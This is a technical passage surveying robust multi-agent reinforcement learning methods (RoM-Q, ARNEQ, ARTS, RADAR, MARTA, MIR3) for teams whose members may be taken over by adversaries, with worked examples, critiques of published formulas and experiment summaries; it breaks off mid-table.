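Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability with which the player takes action $a$. A computer finds the best probabilities with a linear program, in which it looks for the largest number $v$ that satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,b) \ge v \quad \text{for every } b$$

In a zero-sum game, the two players' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own policy.

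Minimax-Q needs a named opponent. A team doesn't know which of its members an attacker will take, so RoM-Q solves a separate linear program for every set of $K$ agents. One training step in state $s$ goes as follows:

1. The team usually takes the joint action with the highest value in the table, and sometimes a random one. It receives a reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$.
2. The algorithm moves the table's entry for that joint action a little towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, just as Q-learning would.
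3. For every set of $K$ agents, a linear program finds the joint policy of the remaining agents that guarantees the highest value when the agents in the set do their worst.
4. The algorithm picks the set with the lowest guaranteed value and stores that value as $V(s)$.
5. Each agent outside this worst set receives its part of the policy from step 3. The agents inside the set keep the policies they had.

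Suppose a team of two has these joint values in some state, and an attacker could take either agent:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 is hostile, agent 1 should play A, which guarantees at least 6. If agent 1 is hostile, agent 2 should play B, which guarantees at least 5. A hostile agent 1 does more damage, so RoM-Q sets the value of the state to 5. Minimax-Q with agent 2 as the named opponent would use 6, and Q-learning would use 10.

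Two of the same researchers had earlier studied a milder version. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) assumed that an attack happens with a known probability $p$ and is equally likely to hit either of two agents. The value of a state is then the average of its values with no attack and under each of the two attacks, weighted by their probabilities. With $p = 0.1$, the value in the example is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 6 = 9.55$.

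If the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the four methods move the previous step's entry towards quite different targets:

| Method | Value of the next state | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 10.0 |
| Klima and colleagues, 10% chance of attack | 9.55 | 9.6 |
| Minimax-Q, agent 2 as the opponent | 6 | 6.4 |
| RoM-Q | 5 | 5.5 |

Klima and colleagues proved that their estimates converge for any fixed probability of attack. Their proof uses the fact that if two tables of values differ by at most 1 in every entry, taking the maximum, the minimum or the same weighted average of each gives results that also differ by at most 1. Multiplying by a discount factor below 1 then shrinks the difference at every update, so the estimates settle on a single answer. Nisioti and colleagues do not prove this for RoM-Q, but its update uses the same operations, so the argument seems to carry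 over under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

### When the caution is worth its cost

In the example, a team trained with Q-learning plays A and A and earns 10 when both agents are loyal. A team that follows the two guarantees plays A and B and earns only 6. But if an attacker takes over agent 1, the second team still earns 5, while the first would earn nothing.

Let $p$ be the probability of an attack, and suppose the attacker always takes over agent 1. On average, the Q-learning team earns $10(1-p)$ and the cautious team earns $6(1-p) + 5p$. The cautious team earns more only if $p$ is above 4/9, or about 44%, which is a higher probability than most designers expect.

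If failure is a disaster, caution is justified even when attacks are unlikely. Suppose the team lost 100 points, instead of scoring 0, when agent 1 played B and agent 2 played A. Caution would then be the better choice once the probability of an attack passed about 4%. This is presumably why Nisioti and colleagues have power grids and networks in mind, where an overload can damage equipment. If failure only means a lower score, the weighted average of Klima and colleagues seems a more sensible target, provided the designer has some idea of how likely an attack is.

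In this example, the RoM-Q pseudocode can also leave agent 1 with a poor policy. Agent 1 makes up the worst set, so step 5 doesn't update its policy. If its stored policy were B, an attacker controlling agent 2 could play A and leave the team with 0, even though agent 1 could have guaranteed 6. The worst set may change as the estimates improve, so agent 1 will probably be updated during training, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that the update is recent. In a team of two, storing agent 1's policy from the other linear program would solve the problem.

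### Who moves first

The formula for $V(s)$ in the RoM-Q paper doesn't match the pseudocode. With $C$ for the set of adversaries, $a_C$ for their actions and $\pi_{-C}$ for the joint policy of everyone else, the formula is

$$V(s) = \min_{a_C}\ \min_{C}\ \max_{\pi_{-C}}\ \sum_{a_{-C}} \pi_{-C}(a_{-C})\, Q(s, a_C, a_{-C})$$

When the formula is read from the outside in, the attacker first picks the agents to corrupt and their actions, and the loyal agents then choose the best reply. In the pseudocode, the loyal agents commit to their policy first and the adversaries reply to it, as in minimax-Q. Both orders give 5 in the example above, so the difference is easy to overlook.

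The matching game with the left and right doors brings it out. Say that a match is now worth 1, and that an attacker controls the second agent. How much the first agent can secure depends on what each side knows when it chooses:

| Order of moves | Value to the team |
|---|---|
| The adversary chooses first, and the loyal agent sees its choice | 1 |
| The loyal agent commits to probabilities, and the adversary knows them but not the actual choice | 0.5 |
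| The loyal agent chooses first, and the adversary sees its choice | 0 |

The published formula gives 1, which is far too optimistic for an agent that must act at the same time as its teammates. The pseudocode gives 0.5. Klima and colleagues seem to make the same mistake, since their formula for two agents also has the minimum outside the maximum. A footnote describes this order as representing an all-knowing attacker who moves last, but the usual reading is that the attacker moves first. In the matching game, an all-knowing attacker who moved last would hold the team to 0, while the formula gives 1.

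The value of 0 applies to the attack that Sun and Wang study, where corrupted members see the central controller's plan before they act. They prove that the team loses nothing by using a deterministic policy against such an attacker, but that randomising can be essential against one who cannot see the current plan. A designer therefore has to know what a compromised member would learn before it acts, since randomising does not help if the controller broadcasts the plan it has randomly chosen.

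RoM-Q agents may lose this protection after training. The linear programs can return a policy that randomizes over actions, but Nisioti and colleagues deploy a greedy, deterministic one. In the matching game, an agent that replaced its 50–50 policy with a fixed choice would guarantee 0 instead of 0.5.

### The number of sets

Solving a linear program for every set of adversaries quickly becomes expensive. Nisioti and colleagues give the number of sets as $N!/(K-N)!$, which must be a misprint, because $K-N$ is negative whenever some agents stay loyal. The right number is

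$$\binom{N}{K} = \frac{N!}{K!\,(N-K)!}$$

A team of ten with one adversary has 10 possible sets of adversaries, while a team of twenty with five has 15,504. With one linear program per set at each step, training the larger team for a million steps would require solving about 15.5 billion linear programs.

Each linear program would also be enormous. In the network that Nisioti and colleagues simulate, every node has four possible actions. For a team of twenty with five corrupted nodes, the program would need a variable for each of the loyal nodes' $4^{15}$ joint actions, about a billion, and the table would need more than a trillion entries for every state. The algorithm therefore could not run on a team of that size even if the five worst agents to lose were already known. Nisioti and colleagues suggest sampling some of the sets or using an approximate solver, which would reduce the number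 of programs but not their size. Later researchers use neural networks instead of tables and sample which agents are adversarial.

Sampling may rarely or never draw the most damaging set of agents. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats finding that set as a separate problem. It describes choosing the most vulnerable agents as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The choice is also tied to the problem of training the adversaries, since the damage from losing a given set depends on how well the adversaries in it learn to attack.

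Another approach is to let a learning algorithm choose which agent fails and when. In *Fault Tolerant Multi-agent Learning With Adversarial Budget Constraints*, the team trains in a game with two additional players. One, the Switcher, makes this choice, and the other controls the failed agent, either at random or with a worst-case policy. The Switcher can thus learn to save its interventions for the moments when a failure matters most. The paper proves that the Q-learning version of its method, MARTA, converges to a unique min-max value. MARTA can also be added to standard deep learning algorithms, and it consistently improved robustness in tests on Level-Based Foraging, Simple Tag and a traffic simulation.

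### A network of two nodes

Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on a simple load-balancing problem. Two connected nodes receive tasks, and each node can hold three. At every step, a new task arrives at each node with probability 0.5. A node can execute a task, pass one to its neighbour, do both or neither. The team earns 8 points per step for each node that hasn't overflowed, and loses 100 points if a node overflows. An episode ends at the first overflow or after 50 steps.

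Node 1 loses 4 points for each task it executes, while node 2 loses only 1, and either node loses 2 points for passing a task on. The team therefore loses the fewest points when node 1 passes all its tasks to node 2, for a total loss of 3 points each, and node 2 executes everything. On average one task arrives per step, equally often at either node, so the team loses about 2 points per step. The two nodes earn 16 points per step between them, which leaves 14, matching the best possible average given by Nisioti and colleagues.

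They trained teams with Q-learning, minimax-Q and RoM-Q for a million steps each, without any attacks, and repeated the whole procedure 40 times. They then calculated an attack from each algorithm's table of values and ran every team against all three attacks for 20,000 steps. In each step, the attacker took over one node with a set probability, which they varied from 0 to 1.

Without an attack, all three algorithms learned to avoid overflows after about 200,000 steps, but in different ways. The Q-learning team let tasks pile up until the nodes were nearly full, because an idle node earns no reward. The minimax-Q team kept loads low or moderate, and its nodes sat idle with one task waiting. Under RoM-Q, both nodes executed tasks frequently, even when only one was waiting.

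These habits largely explain how the teams performed under attack. A corrupted node can push tasks onto a neighbour that is almost full, or stop working and let its own tasks pile up. With an attack at every step, the Q-learning team overflowed often and the minimax-Q team less often, while the RoM-Q team stayed in the safe region most of the time. The Q-learning team's reward fell sharply once the probability of an attack exceeded 0.1. RoM-Q earned the highest reward against all three attacks, but slightly less than Q-learning when there was no attack. Nisioti and colleagues graph these rewards with 95% confidence intervals from the 40 trials.

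The result makes sense because the penalty for one overflow cancels the team's reward from about seven good steps, and a node can protect itself with little loss of reward by keeping some capacity free. RoM-Q learned to keep this margin without being exposed to any attack, which is an advantage when operators cannot risk breaking the system for practice.

Stronger attacks were possible, however. The attacker chooses the node and action that look worst, assuming that the remaining node will respond optimally. In the matching game, such an attacker rates left and right as equally harmful because it expects the loyal agent to match either one. It might then choose the side that the loyal agent always picks and do no harm. The attacker also considers only the damage from a single intervention, and it sometimes executed a task just to make the team incur the penalty for doing so, although this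 made an overflow less likely.

A stronger test would freeze each team's policy and train an attacker against it, as Lin and colleagues did in StarCraft. With two nodes and three tasks per node, there are only 16 states without an overflow, so a computer could calculate the worst attack exactly. RoM-Q might well still win, since a node with spare capacity is hard to overload with any attack, but the margin could be smaller.

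### What a team of two cannot show

The experiment uses two agents, one of them an adversary, which is the smallest possible case and lacks several difficulties of larger teams. A loyal agent has only one teammate, so preparing for any single adversary is the same as preparing for every teammate to be hostile. The experiment therefore cannot show whether RoM-Q avoids the excessive caution that critics found in M3DDPG.

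In a larger team, a loyal agent doesn't know which teammate to guard against, and RoM-Q's calculation partly ignores this. Suppose agent 1 has to rely on either agent 2 or agent 3 for a task worth 10 points, and earns the team nothing if it picks a corrupted one. If agent 1 is the corrupted member, suppose the other two can do the task without it. RoM-Q considers the three possible adversaries separately:

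- If agent 2 is hostile, agent 1 relies on agent 3, and the team secures 10.
- If agent 3 is hostile, agent 1 relies on agent 2, and the team secures 10.
- If agent 1 is hostile, agents 2 and 3 secure 10 by themselves.

The lowest of these is 10, so RoM-Q would value the state as if an attack did no harm. But agent 1 has to choose before it knows who is hostile. If it always relies on the same teammate, an attacker can hold the team to 0, and if it tosses a coin, the team can count on an average of only 5. The trouble comes from letting the loyal agents choose a different policy for each possible set of adversaries. A correct guarantee would require a single policy that has to face all the sets:

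$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{C}\ \min_{a_C}\ \sum_{a_{-C}} \pi_{-C}(a_{-C})\, Q(s, a_C, a_{-C})$$

This value is never higher than RoM-Q's, and in the example it is half of RoM-Q's. Therefore, even a proof that RoM-Q converges would not show that the team can achieve the values it converges to.

Larger teams also have several loyal agents, who may need to randomise together. For example, two of them might have to go to the same side, left or right, while the adversary tries to guess which. The linear program's solution would be for both to go left half the time and both to go right half the time. If the algorithm gives each agent only its own part of that policy, they choose independently and end up on different sides half the time. A shared random number would fix this, as long as the adversary didn't have it too.

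Both nodes in the experiment also see the whole state, including each other's load, and RoM-Q cannot handle hidden information. Like M3DDPG, it also does not let agents use a teammate's past behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that planning for the worst choice of victim can help when two nodes have different costs, but it provides very little evidence about a team of ten.

### An equilibrium that allows for corruption

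*Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea a firmer theoretical basis. In its setting, an attacker can take over any set of up to $k$ out of $n$ agents at deployment and make them do anything. The paper models this as a general-sum Markov game, which resembles a Dec-POMDP but gives each agent its own reward function, so the theory covers tasks that mix cooperation and competition as well as teams with a single goal.

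Their central concept is the adversarially robust Nash equilibrium, or ARNEQ. It adapts the Nash equilibrium to agents that allow for corrupted members when they choose their policies. One way to make the idea precise is to score a set of policies $\pi$, from agent $i$'s point of view, by the lowest return that any permitted attack could leave it with:

$$W_i(\pi) = \min_{\substack{C \not\ni i \\ |C| \le k}}\ \min_{\sigma_C}\ J_i(\pi_{-C}, \sigma_C)$$

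Here $C$ is a set of at most $k$ corrupted agents that doesn't include agent $i$, $\sigma_C$ is whatever policy the attacker gives them, and $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return. The policies are in a robust equilibrium if no agent can raise its $W_i$ by changing only its own policy.

In the table of joint values, with $k = 1$, agent 1 scores 6 by playing A and 0 by playing B. Agent 2 scores 0 by playing A and 5 by playing B. The robust equilibrium is therefore for agent 1 to play A and agent 2 to play B. The ordinary Nash equilibrium is for both to play A, which earns 10 if both are loyal but 0 if an attacker takes control of agent 1.

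Under this definition, the same policy must be used against every permitted set of adversaries. In the task where agent 1 must rely on one of two teammates, agent 1 would choose between them with equal probability and expect 5 under attack, rather than the 10 that RoM-Q calculates.

Nika and colleagues prove that an ARNEQ always exists in general-sum Markov games. For games with a single round, a standard argument is enough. Under a fixed attack, an agent's average return is a linear function of its own action probabilities. Its worst-case return is the minimum of these linear functions, which is a curve without separate peaks, and games with continuous payoffs of this shape always have an equilibrium. Games with many rounds are harder because changing an agent's policy also changes which states it reaches.

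Even when a robust equilibrium exists, a team that converges to it may earn much less than it could. With $k = 0$, the condition above becomes the ordinary Nash condition, and a team with a shared reward can have several Nash equilibria with very different rewards. If two agents earn 10 when both go left and 2 when both go right, then going right together is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone.

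### Learning the equilibrium

Nika and colleagues offer two ways to compute an ARNEQ. The first is model-based, which means it uses the game's transition probabilities and rewards instead of learning purely by trial and error. They prove it converges under standard assumptions but present it as a proof of concept.

The practical method is Adversarially Robust Training, or ART. Each agent learns independently, so the method doesn't need a table of joint action values. It uses stochastic gradient descent ascent, in which the two sides improve their policies in small steps based on sampled experience. If $\theta$ stands for a loyal agent's policy weights, $\phi$ for the adversary's and $J$ for the loyal agent's return, one round of updates looks roughly like this:

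$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\, \nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi)$$

The loyal agent updates its weights to raise its return, the adversary updates its own to lower the loyal agent's return, and the step size $\eta$ scales both updates. Both sides learn at the same time here, whereas RoM-Q solves the inner problem exactly at every step.

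This kind of training can go round in circles, even in the matching game. Suppose the loyal agent goes left with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + x$ and the adversary with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + y$. The probability that they match is then $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2xy$. The safe policy is $x = 0$. If both sides update at once, the new values are

$$x' = x + 2\eta y, \qquad y' = y - 2\eta x$$

Squaring and adding these gives $x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + 4\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$, so the pair moves further from the safe point with every step. With a step size of 0.05, policies that start 0.10 from that point are about 0.16 from it after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. The loyal agent leans left until the adversary learns to go right, then leans right until the adversary learns to go left, and the swings get larger.

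Known remedies include averaging the policies over time and letting one side learn faster than the other. The example still shows why a convergence proof for an exact, model-based method is little evidence that a practical one will converge. ART therefore has to be judged by its experiments. Nika and colleagues tested it in cooperative environments and in ones that mix cooperation and competition, and report that it made the agents more resilient to adversarial behaviour in both.

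### Choosing how many adversaries to prepare for

In both methods, the designer chooses how many adversaries to prepare for. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, at least one will be compromised in about 10% of episodes, but two or more in only 0.4%, so preparing for one adversary would cover nearly every episode. Preparing for two would cover almost all the rest, but the agents would have to rely on each other even less.

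RoM-Q prepares for exactly $K$ adversaries and ARNEQ for up to $k$, but this difference matters less when the team shares one reward and its policies are fixed. An attacker who controls three agents can then let two of them act normally, so the team's worst case never improves when the attacker controls more agents. A guarantee against three adversaries therefore also holds against one or two.

For the same reason, a pure worst-case objective does not account for how well the team does when nobody attacks. In the table of joint values, the robust equilibrium earns 6 with two loyal agents, and the objective would not reward an agent for getting closer to 10. A designer who cares about ordinary performance has to give it some weight, either by assuming a probability of attack, as Klima and colleagues do, or by also training the team in episodes where every member is loyal.

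## Training in teams where some members are replaced by adversaries

M3DDPG and RoM-Q train the team without exposing it to an attack. The obvious alternative is to put adversaries in the team and train them alongside everyone else. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in the same year that Lin and colleagues proposed it. They called their method the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme, or ARTS. (The similarly named ART, by Nika and colleagues, is a different method.)

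### A loyal and a hostile version of every agent

ARTS keeps two policies for each position in the team, one loyal and one adversarial. Before each training episode, it randomly selects a fixed share of the positions to use their adversarial policies. With eight agents and a share of 0.5, four agents try to maximise the team reward and four try to minimise it.

The loyal agents and the adversaries learn at the same time. A central critic estimates the value of the whole team's joint action, including the adversaries' actions. The loyal agents learn to raise this value, while the adversaries learn to lower it. Only the adversaries can see who is on which side, so the loyal agents have to find a policy that works reasonably well with any mixture of teammates.

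In a team of eight with four adversaries, each loyal agent could face 35 different sets of hostile teammates. RoM-Q would go through every possible set, while ARTS trains 16 policies and relies on neural networks to generalise from the sets it samples.

QMIX has to be adapted to this scheme because its mixing network takes a value from every agent, and only some of the loyal policies take part in each episode. Phan and colleagues supply the missing values by working out what the absent agents would have done, without updating those agents' policies.

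The experiments also covered the extreme case in which only one agent stays loyal. Minimax-Q would have to search all the adversaries' joint actions, and seven adversaries with six actions each have 279,936 of them. QMixMax, a variant of ARTS, trains the adversaries with QMIX instead. Each adversary can then pick its own best action, so the search covers only 42 values.

### A factory with crowded conveyor belts

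Phan and colleagues tested ARTS in a simulated factory, a 5 × 5 grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Four or eight agents enter on the left, and each must complete four tasks at the correct machines before leaving on the right. The team earns 1 point for every completed task and every agent that finishes, and loses 0.1 points per step for every agent still at work. Two agents cannot share a position on a belt, so an adversary can do harm just by standing in the way.

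They trained each version 50 times, for 5,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. Their main measure was the completion rate, the share of loyal agents that finished. For testing, they combined loyal policies from one training run with adversaries that usually came from another, so a team could not succeed merely by knowing the habits of the adversaries it had trained with. They drew 50 such pairs for each combination of training methods and ran 100 episodes with each pair.

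Teams trained without adversaries never got more than half of their loyal agents through when adversaries made up at least three-quarters of the team. Teams trained with 75% adversaries did much better. Of these, the eight-agent teams whose members each learned independently with a DQN had a completion rate above 60% even when half or more of the team was adversarial.

This resilience made the agents worse at cooperating. In the eight-agent factory, teams trained with many adversaries had a lower completion rate when their partners were fully cooperative. The loyal agents could not tell cooperative partners from adversaries, so they had learned to avoid all other agents.

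The DQN results probably make ARTS look better than it is. In the eight-agent factory, DQN agents trained without adversaries never finished the task, so adversaries could not make their performance worse. Eight independent learners that share one reward can't easily tell whose action earned it, and this problem is presumably easier when only two of the eight are loyal. The comparison between QMIX teams is fairer because QMIX learned the task without adversaries.

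QMixMax produced poor loyal agents. The number of adversaries cannot fully explain this, because QMIX agents trained in teams of four with a share of 0.75 did well, and that share also leaves only one loyal agent. But the QMixMax adversaries were good at exposing weaknesses in other teams. In the four-agent factory, they kept an average of 67% of loyal agents from finishing, more than any other adversaries. With eight agents, the DQN adversaries from the 0.75 version were the most effective, at 71%. A designer could keep such adversaries to test future teams, since they don't need access to a team's inner workings.

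### RADAR: a varying number of adversaries

ARTS requires the designer to choose the share of adversaries before training. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) removed this choice by drawing the share at random. Its method, RADAR (Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios), trains in phases of ten episodes. It draws a share between 0 and 1 at the start of each phase and afterwards updates either the loyal policies or the adversarial ones, alternating from phase to phase.

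The published formula rounds the number of adversaries up. Followed exactly, it would have a team of four train equally often with one, two, three and four adversaries, and essentially never with none. The code may round differently, but a designer who wants good performance in normal play should include some fully loyal teams in training.

QMIX's mixing network has a fixed number of inputs, so it can't handle a varying number of adversaries. RADAR instead uses an older and simpler method, the value decomposition network (VDN), which adds up the agents' individual values and so works for any number of agents. RADAR needs a separate sum for each side, because the two sides' values are exact opposites and a single sum could settle at 0 without any agent learning anything.

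Let $N$ be the size of the team, $m$ the number of loyal agents in an episode and $G$ the discounted team reward from the current step onwards. RADAR trains the loyal agents' values $Q_i$ and the adversaries' values $\hat{Q}_j$ so that, on average,

$$\sum_{i\ \text{loyal}} Q_i = \frac{m}{N}\,G, \qquad \sum_{j\ \text{hostile}} \hat{Q}_j = -\frac{m}{N}\,G$$

If a team of four has one adversary and earns 8 points, the three loyal agents' values should add up to 6 and the adversary's value should be −6. With two adversaries and the same 8 points, the two loyal agents' values should add up to 4. The factor $m/N$, the fraction of the team that is loyal, keeps a loyal agent's average share at 2 in both cases, so an agent doesn't look more valuable just because fewer loyal agents took part.

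Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in factories with four and sixteen agents and in two predator-prey tasks, one with four predators on a 7 × 7 grid and the other with eight on a 10 × 10 grid. A predator must be able to see another predator to catch a prey.

The evaluation of RADAR used 40 test cases, prepared before training. In 10, unfamiliar but loyal agents replaced half the team. In the other 30, unfamiliar adversaries replaced a quarter, half or three-quarters of the team. The worst-case score was the lowest result across all the cases, adjusted for the number of loyal agents.

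RADAR had the best worst-case score in every task except the small predator-prey one, where ordinary cooperative methods did about as well. With unfamiliar loyal partners, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary methods in three tasks and higher in the sixteen-agent factory. M3DDPG came last on both measures in all four tasks.

The ordinary methods had especially poor worst-case scores in the sixteen-agent factory, although one might expect a larger team to cope better with losing a few members. Guo and colleagues' team of eleven Marines had the same weakness.

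The results also show why it is hard to fix the share of adversaries in advance. In the four-agent factory, training without adversaries worked better than training with half the team hostile, while in the sixteen-agent factory the reverse was true. RADAR came first or second in both without any tuning. When only one agent stayed loyal, the team improved fastest at first and then got worse, as the adversaries learned to block that agent's way.

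However, the test is probably easier than a real attack. Phan and colleagues trained the test adversaries against other teams, so the lowest of 40 scores can be well above what a team would earn against an attacker trained specifically to exploit it. They also trained those adversaries with versions of RADAR, which may have given RADAR an advantage over competing methods. But comparing teams on a single set of test cases takes much less computation than training a new attacker for every team.

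### When one member matters most

ARTS and RADAR choose the hostile members at random, whereas an attacker would choose them carefully. This difference can change which policy a team should learn.

Suppose a crane and nine carriers move goods in a warehouse. The carriers can rely on the crane or do everything by hand. The team earns these rewards:

| Who is hostile | Using the crane | Working by hand |
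|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 70 |
| The crane | 0 | 60 |
| One of the nine carriers | 95 | 60 |
| Average, if each member is equally likely | 85.5 | 60 |
| Worst case | 0 | 60 |

If training makes one random member hostile in each episode, the crane is hostile in only one episode out of ten, so the team learns to use it. If training always makes the most harmful member hostile, the team learns to work by hand. The two policies are equally good when the crane is hostile in about 37% of episodes.

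The better policy depends on the threat. Random sampling is right for accidental breakdowns that are equally likely to affect anyone, but it would leave the team helpless against an attacker who knows about the crane. Random sampling gives the team much more practice without the crane when more adversaries are drawn per episode. With a share of 0.5, the crane is hostile in half of all episodes.

If the choice of victim is learned, the team may alternate between two strategies. Once the team works by hand, disabling the crane does no more harm than disabling a carrier. If training then shifts to disabling carriers, the team may find that using the crane earns 95 instead of 60 and go back to it, until the crane fails again. Random sampling keeps every kind of failure in the training data.

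### MARTA: learning whom to disable, and when

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MARTA, in which a learned Switcher chooses when a fault occurs as well as which agent fails, and a separate controller operates the failed agent. At each step, the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to fail, and the fault may last for several steps.

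The loyal agents maximise the usual discounted team reward. The Switcher minimises that reward, but it also pays a cost $c$ whenever it makes an agent fail. Its objective is to maximise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + c\,f_t\right)\right]$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if an agent is failing at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. In the warehouse, a team that uses the crane loses 100 points if the crane fails and 5 if a carrier fails. With a cost of 10, the Switcher would disable the crane and leave the carriers alone. If $c$ is close to 0, it can cause faults all the time, and the team may become as overcautious as one trained by the older methods. A second version of MARTA gives the Switcher a fixed budget of faults instead of a cost, and includes the remaining budget in the state so that it can save faults for later.

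Two other methods, ROMANCE by Yuan and colleagues (2023) and Wolfpack by Lee and colleagues (2025), also train teams against attackers with a limited budget. ROMANCE uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate its attackers.

### What MARTA's proof guarantees

The exact version of MARTA repeatedly updates an estimate $v$ of the value of each state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for a joint action plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The new estimate is the smaller of two numbers:

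$$(Tv)(s) = \min\left\{\, c + \min_{i,\,a_i}\ \max_{a_{-i}}\ Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\ \ \max_a Q(s,a) \right\}$$

The first number is the value if the Switcher incurs the cost $c$ and agent $i$ takes the most harmful action, with the others responding as well as they can. The second is the value if the Switcher does nothing. In the table of joint values used to explain RoM-Q, the team can earn 10 if both agents are loyal, 5 if agent 1 is hostile and 6 if agent 2 is. With a cost of 2, the first number for agent 1 is 5 + 2 = 7, which is less than 10, so the Switcher makes agent 1 fail. With a cost of 6, it is 11, which is more than 10, so the Switcher does nothing.

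Mguni and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction, meaning that if two estimates differ by at most $d$ in every state, their updated versions differ by at most $\gamma d$. Only one estimate can therefore remain unchanged by the update, which they identify as the min-max value to which the Q-learning version converges. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an estimate that starts with an error of 10 is within 0.1 of this value after 44 updates.

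One step of the published proof can't be right, because it implies that the two numbers in the update are always equal when the two estimates are the same, and in the example with a cost of 2 they are 7 and 10. The contraction still holds without that step, since each of the two numbers changes by at most $\gamma d$, and so the smaller of them does too.

The proofs assume that the environment is ergodic (roughly, that its long-run averages do not depend on where it starts), that rewards have a finite mean square, and that the Switcher intervenes only a finite number of times. They cover values stored in a table and linear approximations, in which the value is a weighted sum of fixed features. With a linear approximation, the final error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error those features allow. This factor is about 2.3 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99, the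 value used in the experiments. Mguni and colleagues say that the guarantees do not extend directly to deep neural networks, which they use in practice.

MARTA's formula, like RoM-Q's published one, lets the loyal agents choose their actions after the faulty agent has picked its own, so the value it converges to may be higher than a deployed team can secure.

### MARTA's results

Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and VDN in four environments. In Traffic Junction, agents have to cross intersections without colliding. The others were Level-Based Foraging, Simple Tag and SMACv2, a harder successor to SMAC. During the tests, one agent malfunctioned with a fixed probability at each step. These are the average final rewards over three training runs:

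| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Simple Tag | 395.3 | 479.8 | 346.8 | 420.3 |
| StarCraft, 3m | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

MARTA improved the average in all twelve comparisons, which is good evidence that it helps. The size of the improvement is less certain. The largest gain, 116.7% for VDN on 3m, is 3.00 points, while the standard deviation of ordinary VDN across the three runs was 3.14. In Level-Based Foraging, MARTA raised QMIX's score by 44.6%, but only to the level ordinary VDN reached when faults were twice as likely.

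The StarCraft scores are also low. The QMIX team here scored 4.87 on SMACv2 with faults at only a fifth of the steps, whereas Lin and colleagues' QMIX team scored 9.39 on 2s3z when a worst-case adversary controlled a Stalker for the whole battle. SMACv2 is harder and may use a different scale, but if the usual maximum of about 20 applies, all of these teams probably lost most of their battles.

The tests were milder than a takeover in that the team usually had long stretches with every member working, because the probability of a fault at each step ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. When Mguni and colleagues raised this probability in Traffic Junction, QMIX deteriorated quickly, while QMIX with MARTA lost no performance.

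Replacing the Switcher with a random trigger made the team do much worse in Simple Tag. In Traffic Junction, the trained Switcher triggered most of its faults at intersections, entrances and exits, where a single bad move can cause a collision. Both results support choosing faults deliberately, at least on tasks where a few moments decide the outcome.

In Simple Tag, MADDPG with MARTA outperformed M3DDPG. Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with the belief-based method EIR-MAPPO. The two did about equally well when the same agent malfunctioned throughout, but MARTA did better in all four environments when the faulty agent could change at every step. The second test favors MARTA because EIR-MAPPO assumes the adversary stays the same for a whole episode.

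### MIR3: the case for training without adversaries

Training against simulated adversaries takes computing time, and the adversaries may be too weak for the team to learn much from them. A team of ten has 1,023 possible sets of one or more adversaries, and training that covers many of them may not explore any properly. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) makes this objection and proposes MIR3, a method that trains only with loyal teammates and limits how strongly each agent's actions depend on its history.

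The measure of this dependence is mutual information. If $h$ is an agent's history, $a$ its action and $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, the mutual information is

$$I(h;a) = H(a) - H(a \mid h)$$

The mutual information between an agent's history and its action measures how much knowing the history helps predict the action. If an agent shoots half the time and retreats half the time, and its history completely determines which it does, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 0 if the agent decides by tossing a coin, or if it always shoots.

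MIR3 subtracts a small penalty from the reward at each step and trains the team to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t;a_t)\right)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A neural network estimates an upper bound on the mutual information, because the exact value is too hard to calculate. The method works with any cooperative algorithm because it changes only the reward.

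The reasoning is that a malicious teammate can influence loyal agents only through what those agents observe. Robots that have learned to wait for every member before moving on will wait forever if one never arrives. A penalty on mutual information discourages such habits unless they earn enough reward to outweigh it.

The experiments compared MIR3 with M3DDPG, ROMAX, RoM-Q and ERNIE, which also treats all other agents as potential adversaries. The researchers froze each trained team and trained a worst-case adversary against it, using each member as the victim in turn. This is a stronger test than RADAR's fixed set of adversaries. They added agents to the StarCraft teams because they found that the standard teams couldn't win with an adversary among them. MIR3 was the most robust method on six StarCraft maps, with either MADDPG or QMIX as the learning algorithm, and it didn't reduce performance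 in normal play.

It was also fast. These are the training times in seconds per epoch:

| Method | StarCraft, MADDPG | StarCraft, QMIX | Robot rendezvous, MADDPG |
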